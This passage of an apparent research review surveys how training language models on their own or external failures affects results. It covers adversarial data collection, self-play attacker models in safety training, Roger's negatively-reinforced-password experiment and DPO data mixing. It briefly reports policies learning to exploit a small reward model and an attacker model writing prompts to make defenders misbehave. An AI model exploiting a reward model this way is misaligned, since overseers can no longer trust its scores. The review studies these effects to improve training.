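Picking the worst of 14 answers instead of 7 also widens the gap, so the age of the rejected responses is not the only difference. In the first round, the initial and current models are the same, so the one-point difference must come from the extra answers or from chance. In later rounds the difference is 4 to 7 points, which suggests that age matters too.

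Stale failures therefore worked better than fresh ones here, even though Tang and colleagues found an advantage for fresh pairs. The delta-learning experiments may explain this, since performance in them rose with the quality gap up to a threshold. If a model's latest answers are the only ones rejected, the gap may be below that threshold. The full method's benefit varied widely between models, raising Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 18.14 to 35.90 percent but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 32.91 to 33.66 percent.

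### Data aimed at one model's weaknesses

The best-controlled evidence on fitting training data to a model's weaknesses comes from adversarial data collection, in which people write questions that a particular model gets wrong. Training on these questions uses correct labels and raises the probability of the right answer, so the results apply to negative training signals only by analogy. They show what happens when a model's current errors determine what it is trained on.

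Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Everyone wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. The first group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, an early language model, and the second group earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model ELECTRA. The third group worked without a model.

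The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained questions that had fooled BERT, the second contained a random selection of questions from the same group of workers, and the third contained questions from the group without a model. The table shows the percentage of answers that BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, got exactly right after training on each set.

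| Trained model | Training questions | New questions that fooled BERT | Earlier questions that fooled RoBERTa | SQuAD | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fooled BERT | 34.4 | 11.0 | 42.6 | 27.2 | 11.5 |
| BERT | Random, same group | 37.7 | 12.4 | 51.9 | 37.5 | 14.4 |
| BERT | Written without a model | 33.6 | 9.1 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa | Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 21.9 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 34.1 |
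| RoBERTa | Random, same group | 48.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 38.1 |
| RoBERTa | Written without a model | 42.9 | 12.8 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions usually helped on adversarial tests but often hurt elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when it trained on ordinary questions instead. DROP was an exception for RoBERTa, perhaps because DROP is also adversarial and requires numerical reasoning, and the workers trying to fool BERT had asked more numerical reasoning questions.

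Both models did better on all 12 outside datasets when trained on a random selection of the group's questions than when trained on those that had fooled BERT. One likely reason is that the questions that fooled BERT covered a narrower range. For example, in samples of 1,130 questions, only 50 of those that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones, probably because BERT was good at dates.

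Wrong labels could be another reason. Suppose 5 percent of questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. If a model never gives those wrong answers and answers 80 percent of the other questions correctly, wrong labels would make up 21 percent of the questions it appears to get wrong. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study, so some wrong labels probably remained. The same problem can affect a language model's own failures if a noisy labeller selects them.

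*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether updating the model would help. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. Some wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and others tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each of 20 rounds on all the data collected so far. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements on the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

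Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but the updated model's data were best by the end. Training on them led to 84.4 percent accuracy and 26 percent fewer errors than training on ordinary data. They also beat the fixed model's data by a statistically significant margin. The updated model's data were the most varied of the three sets. They worked best for training a different model too, so their usefulness was not limited to the model they had targeted.

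These results don't overturn those of Kaushik and colleagues, because the test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two other datasets, accuracy stayed close to its starting level with all three kinds of training data. Repeated rounds therefore improved coverage of a narrow task but showed no advantage outside it.

### Tests with evolving attackers

In recent safety training, one language model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave, and the second learns to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a 17.33 percent greater improvement in safety when the attacker evolves than when it stays fixed. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) reports 12 percent fewer successful attacks than with training on a fixed pool of prompts, and attributes this partly to less overfitting. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in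 *DARWIN*, trained a safety classifier on evolving attacks. It caught an average of 95.0 percent of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks, more than any existing classifier they tested. The existing classifiers had trained on fixed datasets, but they also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolving attacks.

OpenAI has used this approach on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that models quickly overfit to the limited sets of attacks in ordinary safety training. They trained an attacker together with several defending models, because an attacker trained against only one defender can overfit to that defender's quirks. Defenders trained against this improving attacker were the most robust.

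These results support refreshing the data, but they don't compare a model's own failures with another model's, because the defender still writes the responses to the attacker's prompts. New attacks are often more varied than old ones, so part of the benefit may come from variety. An attacker can also make rare failures easier to find, since a prompt that raises a failure's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of 100.

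### Learning from text that training penalises

External failures can contain information that the model doesn't have. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could learn such information even if training only penalised it. The experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 2,560 random passwords of 16 tokens each, drawn from 26 possible tokens.

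The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". Roger then froze the second half of the network and used DPO to penalise 2,560 passwords after that word, with other random passwords as the chosen responses. In the last phase, the DPO training continued while the model also learned to write 95 percent of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse". It was never trained to write the remaining 128.

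After "reverse", the model still gave the tokens of those 128 passwords a probability averaging 13 percent above chance, or about 4.3 percent per token instead of 3.8. The effect was consistent across eight runs. To make a password unlikely, the network had to store some information about it. The last phase taught the model to use that information for most of the passwords, and this partly carried over to the rest.

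The leak was far too small to reveal a password. A 13 percent advantage on each of 16 tokens makes the whole password about seven times as likely as chance, which is still only about one in $6 \times 10^{21}$. The effect appeared only in some Pythia models and only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25 percent of the penalised ones. It also required the two prefixes and the frozen layers. The 13 percent figure is the peak during the last phase. Roger's forum post *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* explains that the network only passed through this state and calls the experiment a "worst-case toy setting".

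Confession training caused factual errors by making false answers more likely, but here the model learned from passwords even though training had only made them less likely. The risk is greatest when an external failure contains a secret or a dangerous detail. A model's own failures usually pose less risk, because the model could already write them. One exception is Roger's example of an AI that discovers a software bug by chance and then memorises it because developers keep penalising its use. Roger recommends that developers limit sensitive information even in examples with the lowest reward, or show that such leaks are very unlikely.

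### Mixing sources

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two models with DPO on equal numbers of pairs from different sources. A reward model ranked each model's own answers, and the external answers came from two public datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the pairs | Tülu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 |
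|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| External | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

An even mixture of the model's own answers and external ones worked best every time, and it also beat other proportions on UltraFeedback. The two sources seem to have different strengths. Llama's own answers led by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, while external answers led by about 3 points on creative writing and recommendations. Sampling more varied answers from Llama alone did not produce the same gain, but those answers were also of lower quality.

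*AIR* tests Tülu again, this time with matched quality gaps. Pairing one of the model's own answers with external ones raised its average score by 1.38 points over using only external pairs and by 2.56 over using only its own pairs. Both studies are good evidence for mixed preference data, but they don't show that the mixed failures caused the improvement, because the chosen responses changed as well.

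### Refreshing failures and keeping old ones

A developer can choose how often to refresh the data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version of DPO that updates the model generating the answers every $s$ training steps. At $s = 1$, every answer comes from the latest model, while a larger $s$ allows answers from older versions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested both collecting new data and keeping old data. In each of four rounds, they sampled new answers from the latest policy, trained a new reward model on preferences between them, and trained a policy against that model. A much larger reward model replaced human judges. After one round, policies that moved far from their starting point learned to exploit the small reward model, and their true scores fell below zero. After four rounds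 with fresh preferences, scores stayed positive at similar distances, although most methods gained little after the third round.

Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round, but it also gave the model up to four times as much data. When the amount of data was held constant, a sample from all rounds worked only slightly better than the newest data alone, so most of the benefit of keeping old data may have come from having more data. The experiment used small models, and the old and new answers trained the reward model rather than the policy directly.

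When Wolf and colleagues refreshed the data but continued training from the latest policy, the policy often failed to recover if it had already learned to exploit the reward model. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable approach, but it discarded any useful progress the policy had made.
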